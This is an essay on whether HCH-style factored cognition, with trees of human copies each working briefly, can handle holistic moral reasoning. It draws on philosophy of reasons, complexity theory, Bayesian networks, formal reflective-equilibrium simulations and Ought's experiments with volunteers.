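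At 15 minutes each, checking the pairs would take one person about 48 hours, and checking the triples another 285 hours. Checking every subset would take about 30 years of nonstop work. Idealised HCH could run all these checks at once, but somebody would still have to read the results, and the top node has only 15 minutes.

The tree can skip most of these combinations. It has to check a combination only if the considerations in it mean something together that they don't mean separately. If every consideration had a fixed weight, 20 checks would be enough, and the top node could add up the weights.

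Geoff Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, shows why such adding fails in general. In one of his examples, a bomb goes off only if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Both are now up, and a villain in each city is trying to reach the switch and flip it. People should panic if exactly one villain succeeds, but not if both do or neither does. Let x₁ be 1 if the London villain succeeds and −1 if he fails, and define x₂ in the same way for Chicago. Suppose fixed weights w₁ and w₂ tell people to panic whenever

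w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ 0

If both villains succeed, people should not panic, so w₁ + w₂ must be below 0. If both fail, −w₁ − w₂ must be below 0 too. Adding these two conditions gives 0 < 0, so no weights can satisfy both.

Keeling allows that someone could answer that there is only one reason to panic, which is that the bomb will go off. His main argument therefore uses more ordinary cases. In some, either of two factors is enough to justify an act, and in others both are necessary. In both kinds, having only the first factor must lead to the same verdict as having only the second. The total is w₁ − w₂ with only the first factor and w₂ − w₁ with only the second. Each total is the negative of the other, so they can lead to the same verdict only if both are zero. A tie would then have to justify the act in the first kind of case but not in the second.

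Punishment seems to require both factors. If desert sets an upper limit, the state may punish someone only if they both deserve it and it would do some good, so even a large deterrent effect can't make up for a complete lack of desert. A human at the top of the tree can apply a rule like this instead of adding up scores, but only if some reply mentions it.

The second run followed links between considerations instead of checking every combination. Weak connection affected desert, and the missing amends then affected it again, so the run combined three considerations without anyone examining all 1,140 triples. This takes much less work, but it finds only the links that some node reports.

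Nobody in the tree is well placed to decide which links to report. The copy that thought about identity understood its finding but had never heard of the shopkeeper, and the top copy, which had, saw only a summary of the finding. If the lower copy lists everything its finding might affect, the top copy gets too much to read, but if it lists only what seems important, it is guessing about a case it hasn't seen. A reasonable compromise is to tell every copy the original question, though reading it takes up some of the copy's 15 minutes.

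### Whether moral questions are harder to divide

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons suggests that moral considerations are especially hard to weigh separately. He holds that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case, and against it or not at all in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), a remark's being funny is often a reason to make it. If the remark would also be offensive, its being funny may be no reason at all, and in some settings it is a reason to keep quiet.

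The significance of the 45 years since the robbery also depends on other facts. They count in favour of leniency if the man spent them reforming and helping his victim, but against it if he spent them intimidating witnesses. A node asked only whether the passage of time favours leniency couldn't give a useful answer.

Dancy thinks holism supports particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that holism is compatible with principles, because a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts. For example, Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness is a reason for an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law. This single principle determines when happiness counts and when it doesn't.

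Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge respond that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good is being a pleasure without malice, then it is no accident that malicious pleasures aren't good. They also argue that people could not judge new cases reliably unless only a limited number of features counted as reasons and only a limited number of conditions changed their effect, in regular ways. Critics object that people gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles.

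If McKeever and Ridge are right, Hugh could in theory divide moral questions well. His question about the passage of time would include a list of the conditions that change its effect, such as whether the man had made amends. But their reply to Dancy shows only that principles with such lists are possible. On an open question, nobody has the complete list yet, and working it out may be most of the task.

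Many particularists go further than holism and deny that anyone can state in finite terms how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) argues that this position leaves them with no clear idea of what a reason is. They say that a reason "counts in favour" of an act, but this is hard to understand without a general account of how counting in favour of an act affects whether one should do it. This would be a problem for a tree whose nodes report reasons to one another, because a parent node told that the man's age counted in favour of leniency wouldn't know what to do with the reply.

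*What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) connects this debate with Fodor's by arguing that the frame problem supports the claim that exceptionless principles cannot fully capture morality, and that people can master morality without them. If so, a node that sees a whole case may judge it well without being able to say how. It would then have trouble writing subquestions, because it couldn't tell the other copies what to look for.

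All of this applies to factual questions too. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, unless someone has just washed the street. Factual answers can also depend on remote considerations, as when the age of the sun was relevant to the origin of species. But in the robbery case, the factual part is the easiest to divide. A node can find out how often the police catch people decades after a crime without knowing anything about identity. Douglas's guess that this is rare would help the top node whatever it later learned, whereas the question of what the man deserves changed twice as other replies came in.

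Moral questions are probably harder to divide, but only by degree. The larger difference is that a bad division is harder to notice. If engineers divide the design of a bridge badly, they find out when the parts don't fit. The first run divided a moral question badly and still produced an answer that reads well.

### Checking the tree without an answer key

To find out whether the first run had gone wrong, someone could ask what most people think. In *Statutes of limitations and personal identity*, Christian Mott gave 275 people a story about John, who drives home drunk without hitting anything and is later identified from a security video. The delay varied between participants, from one day to thirty years. The longer it was, the less people agreed that it was right to arrest and punish him (a standardised effect of −0.32). After longer delays, they also thought John less connected to the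 man who drove drunk, which accounted for part of the drop in agreement.

This gives some support to Parfit's view as a description of how people think, as do Mott's other four experiments. But in the first experiment, a belief that John had earned the right to stop worrying predicted leniency much more strongly than connectedness did. Mott also cites a study by Kevin Tobia in which people were more willing to say that someone remained the same person after changing for the better than for the worse. A reformed robber might therefore seem more fully the same man, which doesn't fit easily with Parfit's view.

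The first run's verdict conflicts with a common intuition, which is a reason to re-examine the verdict but doesn't show that it's wrong. Hugh's enlightened judgement might differ from the popular one, and HCH would be pointless if it could only repeat what most people already think.

Philosophers don't agree on the answer either. Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, argue that blameworthiness can diminish over time. In one of their examples, Leon commits a mass murder at 30, and 500 years later he has a saintly character and no memory of the crime. They think he is no longer to blame. Randolph Clarke, in *Still Guilty*, thinks Leon is still to blame. He objects that if blameworthiness ended when someone lost the attitudes behind their crime, death would make Hitler blameless.

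Even if Clarke is right, the question of the sentence remains open, because he separates being blameworthy from deserving punishment. Someone who has served their sentence may owe nothing more and still be guilty. Matheson has since asked what kind of blame could still suit a wrongdoer who has apologised, compensated the victim, reformed and been forgiven by the victim. In *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, Clarke answers that somebody else who has not yet discussed the matter with the wrongdoer may still reasonably hold it against them. Other critics of Parfit, influenced by Kant, say people have good practical reasons to set aside his theory of identity when they decide what to do. Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that these replies fail.

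A more useful check is to compare the tree's answers with each other. Hugh could show the top node a finding that a lower node made but did not pass on, and see whether the answer changes. In the first run it would, since the top node would no longer infer full punishment from the fact that the man is the same person. So the run lost something that mattered by Hugh's own standards, even though nobody knows what punishment is right. Hugh could also divide the question differently, perhaps by asking first how the man has changed, and compare the two answers. If they differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete.

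These checks can reveal a mistake but can't rule one out. Restoring lost findings works only if some copy made them. If no copy of Hugh ever wonders whether identity has degrees, every version of the tree may agree that the man deserves full punishment.

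## Mathematical results and simulations on revising beliefs in parts

The first run of the robbery case went wrong partly because Hugh asked his questions badly. To find out whether division itself does harm, we can suppose that somebody has already written down every relevant belief and every link between them. The remaining task is to make the beliefs fit together. Logicians and computer scientists have worked out how much work this can take and when separate parts can share the work.

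### The cost of revising everything at once

Suppose the coffee drinker believes that their friend is decent, that the friend knows about the boycott, and that no decent person who knows about it would buy the brand. The coffee drinker then learns that the friend bought it. They have to give up one of the three beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which. If they faced ten such conflicts at once, they could restore consistency in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways by giving up one belief per conflict.

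If the conflicts are unrelated, the drinker can settle them separately and consider only 30 options. This shortcut fails if the conflicts share beliefs, because repairing one may undo the repair of another.

Eiter and Gottlob (1992), in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals*, studied several proposed methods of revising a set of logical sentences. They worked out how hard it is, in the worst case, to tell whether a given conclusion still follows after the revision. For most of the methods, this problem falls in a class called Π₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. (NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, such as large sudokus.) Revision seems to be harder because the conclusion has to hold after every minimal repair, and confirming that a repair is minimal requires ruling out all the smaller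 ones.

Reflective equilibrium takes many successive revisions. In *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* (1993), Eiter and Gottlob found that questions about a sequence of revisions are also complete for Π₂ᵖ, meaning they are as hard as any problem in that class. If the questions may contain negations between the steps, they become complete for PSPACE, a larger class that contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

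Reflective equilibrium requires beliefs to support one another as well as be consistent. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, gave this idea a mathematical form. A person sorts claims into accepted and rejected. They should accept or reject two claims together if the claims support each other, and accept exactly one if the claims conflict. Each of these constraints has a weight, and the most coherent sorting satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

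Often no sorting satisfies every constraint. If each of three claims conflicts with the other two, at least two of them must go on the same side, so at least one constraint fails. Someone who looked at only one pair would see no difficulty.

Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent sorting is NP-hard. No known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists think none exists. Thagard and Verbeurgt therefore suggested faster methods that usually find a good sorting but may miss the best. In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, van Rooij and Wright object that such methods can't explain how people maximise coherence, because a method that sometimes misses the maximum is computing something else. This is a fair objection to a theory of how people think, but it matters less for HCH, where a very coherent answer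 might be good enough.

These results don't favour an undivided thinker, because Hugh would face the same exponential growth if he worked alone for a century. They also concern the worst case, and people's beliefs may have a structure that makes them easier to revise.

### Messages between neighbouring beliefs

A table giving a probability for every combination of 30 yes-or-no beliefs has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 entries. A Bayesian network avoids this table by linking each belief only to the ones it directly depends on. If the 30 beliefs form a chain, the network needs a four-entry table for each of the 29 neighbouring pairs, or 116 entries in all.

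The dispute over the age of the sun gives a chain of three beliefs. The first is that gravity alone heats the sun, the second is that the sun is less than 100 million years old, and the third is that natural selection produced the living species. With invented numbers, a naturalist's network might look like this:

- Gravity alone heats the sun: 80%.
- The sun is young: 95% if gravity alone heats it, and 10% otherwise.
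- Natural selection produced the species: 20% if the sun is young, and 80% otherwise.

The probability that the sun is young is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. The probability of natural selection is therefore 0.78 × 0.2 + 0.22 × 0.8, or about 33%. When a physicist discovers that nuclear reactions heat the sun, the probability that the sun is young falls to 10%, and the probability of natural selection rises to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 74%.

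The only message needed to update the belief in natural selection is the new probability that the sun is young. Messages can also go the other way, so fossil evidence for natural selection would count against a young sun. In a chain of 30 beliefs, 29 messages in each direction are enough to update every belief, with exactly the same results as the table with a billion entries would give.

This works because the sun's source of heat matters to natural selection only through the sun's age. Once the naturalist knows the age, learning about the heat source doesn't further change the naturalist's belief about natural selection. Glymour suggested, in reply to Fodor, that theories connect only at certain points, and a Bayesian network makes this idea precise.

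The chain is isotropic, since evidence about any belief can change any other. Passing similar messages can also identify the most probable combination of all 30 beliefs, which is a property of the whole set. So a reasoner can be isotropic, and sensitive to at least some properties of the whole, even if each part communicates only with its neighbours.

### Treewidth

Beliefs rarely form a chain, so a programmer groups the beliefs in a more tangled network into overlapping clusters and arranges the clusters in a tree. Every belief must be in at least one cluster, and any two directly linked beliefs must be in a cluster together. If a belief is in two clusters, it must also be in every cluster on the path between them. The width of the arrangement is one less than the number of beliefs in its largest cluster, and the network's treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement.

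A chain has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and a network in which all 30 beliefs are directly linked has treewidth 29. The standard exact method needs a table for each cluster of beliefs, and the table doubles in size with each belief added to the cluster. At treewidth 25, the largest cluster has 26 beliefs and its table has 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 entries. A sparsely linked network of a million beliefs can therefore be easier to update than a densely linked network of 40.

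Bertolero and Griffiths (2014), in *Is Holism A Problem For Inductive Inference?*, used this fact to answer Fodor. Fodor argued that because everything is connected, reasoning about everything must take an infeasible amount of computation. But the amount depends on how densely the beliefs are connected, and he never showed that they are densely connected. Carruthers's argument for modules has the same gap.

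They tested the idea on ConceptNet, a database of facts written by volunteers, such as "eating is motivated by survival". Using only the highly rated facts, they built a network of 25,561 concepts and 33,768 links, or about 1.3 links per concept. They then simulated learning by letting the network grow from a single concept or link, and measured its largest cluster as it grew. The cluster grew roughly in proportion to the network at first and then more slowly. They concluded that holism may not make such reasoning require too much computation.

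The data support this less well than Bertolero and Griffiths suggest. The table doubles in size with every belief added to a cluster, so it can still become too large even if clusters grow more slowly than the network. If the largest cluster grew as the square root of the network, a network of 10,000 beliefs would have a cluster of 100, and its table would have about 10³⁰ entries. The published graph plots cluster sizes on a scale that runs to 2,500, so the largest clusters presumably had far more than 26 members. A better arrangement might have had smaller clusters, since the quick method they used doesn't always find the best one. They also recognise that a concept in their network isn't the same as a belief in Fodor's sense.

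A network with so few links can have large clusters because a few concepts have hundreds of links. If many beliefs jointly determine another, they must all be in the same cluster as that belief, since the effect of each may depend on the rest. Overall moral verdicts seem to be determined this way. If 20 considerations bear directly on whether the robber should be punished, the cluster containing them and the verdict needs 2²¹ = 2,097,152 entries, twice the number of subsets in the robbery case. It would need far fewer if the considerations combined by a simple rule, such as adding up weights, but Keeling's examples suggest they don't always.

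### Who draws the network

The larger problem with this reply to Fodor is that somebody has to know which beliefs to link before any messages can pass. If the naturalist's network had no link between the sun's age and natural selection, the calculation would not reveal the omission.

Thirty beliefs form 435 pairs. If each pair may or may not be linked, there are 2⁴³⁵ possible networks, or about 10¹³¹, even ignoring the direction of the links. Programs can learn a network from data, and some methods get closer to the right one as the data accumulate, although the general problem is NP-hard. But they need many recorded cases. A doctor can collect thousands of patients' symptoms and diagnoses, whereas nobody has a record of correct answers to open moral questions.

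### Beliefs that split into separate parts

Some beliefs may have no links between them. Suppose someone has beliefs about the weather and about a chess tournament. The beliefs split if everything the person believes follows from one set of sentences about the weather and another about the tournament, with no basic statement appearing in both sets. There may be several ways to split someone's beliefs, but in 1999 the logician Rohit Parikh proved that exactly one is the finest, meaning that its parts cannot be divided further.

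The split depends on what the beliefs imply together, not on how the person words them. "It will rain or Ann will win" and "It will rain or Ann will not win" both mention the weather and the tournament. But together they imply only that it will rain, so they don't connect the two subjects.

Parikh proposed that when someone learns a fact that concerns only one part of their beliefs, they should leave the other parts unchanged. The usual rules for rational revision don't require this, so they allow a person who learns something surprising about the weather to abandon all their beliefs about chess. Parikh's rule excludes this and also saves work. If ten basic statements split into two parts of five, a reasoner has to consider 32 + 32 = 64 combinations of true and false instead of 1,024.

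A tree of copies could safely give each part to a different node, but moral beliefs probably don't divide into many separate parts. Parfit's view about personal identity affected punishment, promises, prudence and the sharing of burdens, and a principle such as "Do whatever has the best consequences" connects every act with facts of every kind. Even a cake recipe is connected to moral beliefs if it includes eggs, because it might be wrong to eat them.

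Open questions also tend to make beliefs harder to split into parts. Suppose Hugh believes that if identity has degrees, old offenders deserve less. If he is undecided about both halves of this belief, the conditional connects them, so they have to be in the same part. But if he is already certain that identity has degrees and that old offenders deserve less, the conditional adds nothing to what he believes, and the two beliefs can go into different parts.

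This also exposes a weakness in Parikh's rule, which uses a person's conclusions but not their reasons. Hugh may believe that old offenders deserve less only because he thinks identity has degrees. If he learns that identity does not have degrees, the rule requires him to keep believing that they deserve less, because that belief is in another part. A tree that followed the rule would need a record of why Hugh believed each thing.

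### How people's beliefs come apart

People seem to store their beliefs in pieces, though not the pieces that Parikh described. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), argue that the mind has many separate stores of information, called fragments, and that a person usually revises only one at a time. Two fragments can contain the same belief, or beliefs that contradict each other.

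Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw part of their evidence from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In another room, experimenters ring the bell without giving food until the dog stops salivating. When they take the dog back to the first room, it salivates at the bell again. The same thing happens with people, in some experiments after as many as 160 trials of unlearning. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the unlearning changed only the fragment that was active in the second room.

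They also cite the philosopher David Lewis, who noticed that his beliefs about Princeton were inconsistent. He had thought that a certain street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had used different beliefs on different occasions, so the conflict had caused no trouble.

If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, people don't revise their beliefs as a single web, so Fodor's Quinean claim is false as a description of them. However, Lewis's example suggests that fragments are a poor model for good reasoning. Fragments can overlap and contradict one another for years, which Parikh's parts can't do because they share no basic statements.

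Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, accepts this drawback. He argues that people can revise their beliefs in a reasonable time only by using modules and shortcuts, and that such a system will leave some beliefs practically impossible to revise and some inconsistencies that it cannot fix. He thinks research on distorted memories and delusions supports this. One of his examples is the Capgras delusion, in which a patient believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them.

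Fragments complicate the assumption that all nodes in HCH share Hugh's beliefs. The copies have the same memories, but a question about punishment and a question about old friends may bring up different fragments. Two copies could then give inconsistent answers before either has learned anything new. But if copies in the tree are asked about a subject in many ways, together they may draw on more of Hugh's beliefs than he would thinking about it alone.

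### What a tree can compute

An idealised tree can maximise coherence without any node considering every possible sorting. Suppose Hugh has written down 30 claims and the constraints between them. The top node asks two copies for the best sorting, telling one to accept the first claim and the other to reject it. Each copy does the same with the second claim, and so on. After 30 levels, about a billion copies each have one complete sorting to score. Every copy above them compares two scores and reports the better sorting, so the top node ends up with the most coherent one.

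This is a counterexample to the idea that only an undivided reasoner can find the best overall set of beliefs. Each message is short and each copy understands its task. But every question must include the list of claims, so someone must already have found the relevant ones.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worked out how far such methods can go. His results treat a human as someone who can do any calculation whose length grows only moderately (polynomially) with the length of the question. They also assume that training has produced a model that behaves exactly as the ideal procedure would. A procedure "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy that makes the model's answers correct. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) lists these results:

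| Procedure | Class it provably accesses | Problems in the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating one person | P | Those a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Those it can solve with polynomial memory |
| Weak HCH | EXP | Those it can solve in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Those whose solutions it can check in exponential time |
| Strong HCH | R | Those that some program always settles eventually |

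Hubinger had previously proved only that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. The difference depends partly on how deep the tree is allowed to be. If the number of levels grows only polynomially with the length of the question, one computer could work through the tree branch by branch with polynomial memory, so the tree can't solve problems outside PSPACE. The proof for EXP uses a tree with as many levels as the computation has steps, and that number can be exponential.

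Both classes contain the problems at the start of this section, because maximising coherence, revising a set of sentences and following a sequence of revisions are all in PSPACE, which is contained in EXP. So if Hugh can write the problem down, the amount of computation holistic revision needs doesn't put it beyond idealised weak HCH, though a real tree would soon run out of copies.

### Computing without understanding

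The proofs rely on Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that can run any program. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules.

A node in weak HCH works out what the machine is doing at step 1,000 by asking which state the machine was in at step 999, which symbol it was reading, and which symbols were on either side. The node then applies the machine's rule to get the next step. The copies it consults ask about step 998, and so on back to the start. No copy sees the whole tape. A copy can ask about step 10³⁰⁰, because that number has only 301 digits and fits on a page.

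Strong HCH can run the machine more directly. Each copy performs one step and passes the tape to the next copy as a chain of pointers. A copy opens only the pointer to the square the machine is reading, so the tape can be as long as necessary.

This suggests a general reply to Fodor. If Hugh's thinking is a computation that somebody could write down as a program, a tree of his copies could carry out a century of his undivided thought, with each copy performing one tiny step. The tree would reproduce his thinking exactly, even if it was isotropic or Quinean.

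But the copies would be following rules for symbols they didn't understand, as in Yudkowsky's Chinese Room Bureaucracy. Christiano trusted HCH because a person with good judgement makes each decision. In this tree, the copies don't use their moral judgement, and anyone who could read the table of rules would do just as well. Any reason to trust the answer must come from the program. If the program faithfully simulates Hugh, we are trusting the simulated Hugh, who hasn't divided his thinking.

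A tree can deserve trust even if no node sees all the work. Nobody in the multiplication tree does, but Hugh knows why the method gives the right product. He can also understand why the search for the most coherent sorting works. But he lacks a method for open moral questions that he has similar reason to trust. Hubinger's theorems don't supply one, because they establish only that a suitable strategy exists for each well-defined problem in a class, and Hugh would still have to find that strategy.

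### Simulating reflective equilibrium

Hugh might use reflective equilibrium itself as the method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure that a computer can run. The simulated person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences they accept about some topic, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The program scores each combination by a formula:

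Z = α_A · A + α_S · S + α_F · F

A (account) measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. S (systematicity) is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences. F (faithfulness) measures how many of the original commitments the person has kept. The weights on A, S and F add up to 1.

The program keeps the commitments fixed while it finds the best theory for them, then keeps the theory fixed while it finds the best commitments. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. The score never falls, but the program may stop at a combination that is not the best overall, because a better one might require changing the theory and the commitments together.

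In one example with seven sentences, sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies sentences 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4. A person who starts by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5 has contradictory commitments, because 2 rules out 4. From that starting point, the program gives up sentence 2 and adopts sentence 1 as its only principle, since 1 explains the other three commitments, which seems to be what a sensible person would do.

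Beisbart and colleagues then ran the program 500 times on these seven sentences with random starting commitments, and 95% of the runs ended at the best possible score. In another 500 runs, which used four fixed sets of starting commitments and random weights, 88% did.

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model much more widely. They generated 50 random sets of arguments for each of four topic sizes, from six to nine sentences plus their negations. They combined these with 20 sets of starting commitments, 36 sets of weights and four versions of the program, making 576,000 set-ups.

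Two of the versions search widely, as the original does, choosing from all theories or all sets of commitments at each step. The other two can change the attitude to only one sentence at a time, by accepting it, rejecting it or suspending judgement. With nine sentences, a wide search compares 3⁹ = 19,683 sets of commitments, but a narrow search has only 18 alternatives to its present set. Freivogel and Cacean's *Introduction* compares the combinations of theory and commitments to the squares of a chessboard. A wide search covers a whole row or column at once, while a narrow one covers only nearby squares.

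The versions also differ in whether the penalty for a mismatch grows in proportion to its size (linear) or with the square of its size (quadratic). The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* gives these averages:

| Version | Distinct end points with the best score | Runs that ended at the best score | Best-scoring combinations that some run reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide search, quadratic (the original) | 76% | 75% | 49% |
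| Wide search, linear | 73% | 73% | 33% |
| One change at a time, linear | 45% | 54% | 14% |
| One change at a time, quadratic | 33% | 35% | 27% |

The original model did worse here than in its authors' smaller tests, and the narrow searches did worse still. Their end points were also less often optimal when the topic had more sentences, which is worrying because real topics have many more than nine. A narrow search can get stuck when an improvement requires two changes at once. For example, Hugh's views might fit together better if he gave up both a principle about desert and a judgement about the robber, but less well if he gave up only one of them.

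The averages hide large differences, however. When the weights favoured systematic theories over a close match with the commitments, the linear version of the narrow search did at least as well as the wide searches. Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about which version is best, and they warn against extrapolating to larger topics. According to their *Summary*, a philosopher's reconstruction of the trolley problem used 25 sentences, so a wide search would have to compare 3²⁵, or roughly 850 billion, sets of commitments at each step.

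The simulations compare ways of searching and don't test what happens when each part has only some of the information. Even a narrow search calculates the score from the person's complete theory and commitments, which perhaps no node in HCH could see in full. The narrow searches therefore don't represent trees, and the wide ones don't represent undivided thinkers. If anything, a wide search would suit an idealised tree better than a lone person, since 12 levels of copies asking ten questions each could examine all 850 billion sets.

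The model also assumes that every relevant sentence, and every argument connecting the sentences, is available from the start. The program therefore couldn't fail for lack of a sentence or argument, as the first run of the robbery case did.

In another example by Beisbart and colleagues, the person starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7. Two combinations share the best score, one based on sentence 1 and the other on sentence 2, and the program reaches one or the other by chance. Two copies of Hugh whose work is to be combined could therefore start with the same commitments, reason equally well, and report contradictory conclusions about sentence 4.

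Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found a similar difficulty in a model of a whole community. Every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but getting the community to settle on a small number of equilibria was surprisingly hard, even with many restrictions on how the members deliberated. A node that received several such equilibria from its copies would have to choose between them or start adjusting again, because it couldn't simply join them together. Either way, it would need to know what each copy had given up.

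## Experiments with people who each see part of a problem

HCH depends on how well people can write for a reader who knows nothing about their work. No theorem establishes how well they do this, and Ought tried to find out with volunteers. Psychologists had studied a related question since 1985 by giving the members of a group different facts and watching them decide together.

### Ten minutes each

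In the autumn of 2018, Ought ran a relay in which players took turns working on a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One simple puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes before someone new took over the notes and code. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

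In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report that 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. The volunteers spent 48 hours in all, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. Fifteen of the problems had no more than five players. One person with the same amount of time might also have left many of the problems unsolved, but Ought did not run that comparison. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

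The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on one problem. Their program had to keep track of which digits a number contained, and one line wrongly recorded the first digit as missing. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding a bug is a small isotropic task, since any line might be responsible, and each player had ten minutes to read the problem, the notes and the code.

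One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Similar notes to the ten-page document could also stall a chain of copies trying to avoid Harth's alternating problem. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes, and others labelled the parts that later players could skip, but Ought didn't test how much this helped.

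A participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Rohin Shah had thought this plausible before anyone played. If it happened often, some of the four successes were really one person's work.

### Trees of questions

Everyone in the relay could read the original problem. Ought's Mosaic sessions were closer to HCH, because participants split questions into subquestions for one another. In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants had 90 seconds for each piece of work. The usual task was a reading comprehension question from the SAT, an American college entrance test.

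One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes, but the tree needed at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few questions. Ought was still confident that they could learn to answer these questions reliably with more practice and time, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the difficult part. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write.

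In March 2019 Ought switched from experiments in which people divided up the work of solving a problem to ones in which they divided up the work of checking an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task had turned out to need an extremely large tree of subproblems, and that checking is often easier than solving, as with a sudoku. In the new experiments, a judge had to choose between two answers to a question such as what a critic thought of an album. Two experts had read the review, and one was trying to mislead the judge, who could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six further questions. Each went to another judge, who had to decide which expert was answering it honestly.

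These trees also grew large. In one, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question. Ought later had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which made the trees manageable.

Ought had also expected players to discover good ways of dividing questions by trying to win. Many of the strategies they found suited only the rules of the game or music reviews, and Ought's staff found it hard to do better. Ought decided that a few people would have to concentrate on finding better strategies. This fits Harth's suspicion that choosing the questions is much of the work of thinking, though the players were part-timers at an unfamiliar game.

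### Judging an argument one step at a time

In its next experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) divided the problem itself. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

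The experiment produced 2,722 judgements. For each row of the table, Ought used the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of all accepted claims true:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
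| An argument with subclaims, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

So judges who each saw one step could sometimes tell a good argument from a bad one. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and accuracy depended heavily on them. It was 69% when a step passed if even the most doubtful judge gave it more than about a 23% chance, and 55% when the median judge had to give it at least 75%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The results also don't establish that arguments with subclaims did better than quotations alone, since the difference is small and some judges in the last row had more text to read.

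The mistakes bear more directly on Fodor's argument. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the critic called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across remarks, such as a mention that one was a college graduate, and nobody could fit it into a 200-character quotation. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. In one review, a long paragraph about a woman's bad luck conveyed that the critic liked the film, though no single sentence did. This looks like a small case of the Quinean difficulty, because the support came from the passage as a whole.

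Another argument was missing a step. The claim was that the critic was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the critic was glad it was spreading, but the critic was pleased by its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation could show that a step was missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted under one of the settings. Ought proposed letting the second expert write objections in their own words, which would probably have caught this error.

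### Harth's prediction

Harth predicted with 85% confidence that Ought would not get newcomers to a subject to solve a textbook's hardest exercise in this way. The prediction has held so far, as Ought has published no such result.

This is weak evidence that it can't be done, because a prediction that Ought would not demonstrate it would also come true if Ought stopped trying. Ought had already moved from dividing solutions to dividing evaluation when Harth wrote, and it then turned to language models. Ought (2023) announced in September that it had transferred most of its staff to Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, and expected to do very little itself for the next few years.

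### How people choose where to divide a task

Ought's later work with models made the search for a good division more systematic. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a human developer starts with a trivial division of a task, compares the results with answers known to be right, finds the step that went wrong, and divides or changes it, repeating the process as often as necessary. The method depends on having the right answers, which nobody has for an open moral question.

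People do divide some tasks well without such help. Suppose a journey takes six turns, with three choices at each, and every good route crosses a bridge after the third turn. A traveller who plans the whole journey at once has 3⁶ = 729 routes to consider, but planning the halves before and after the bridge separately leaves only 27 + 27 = 54 shorter routes.

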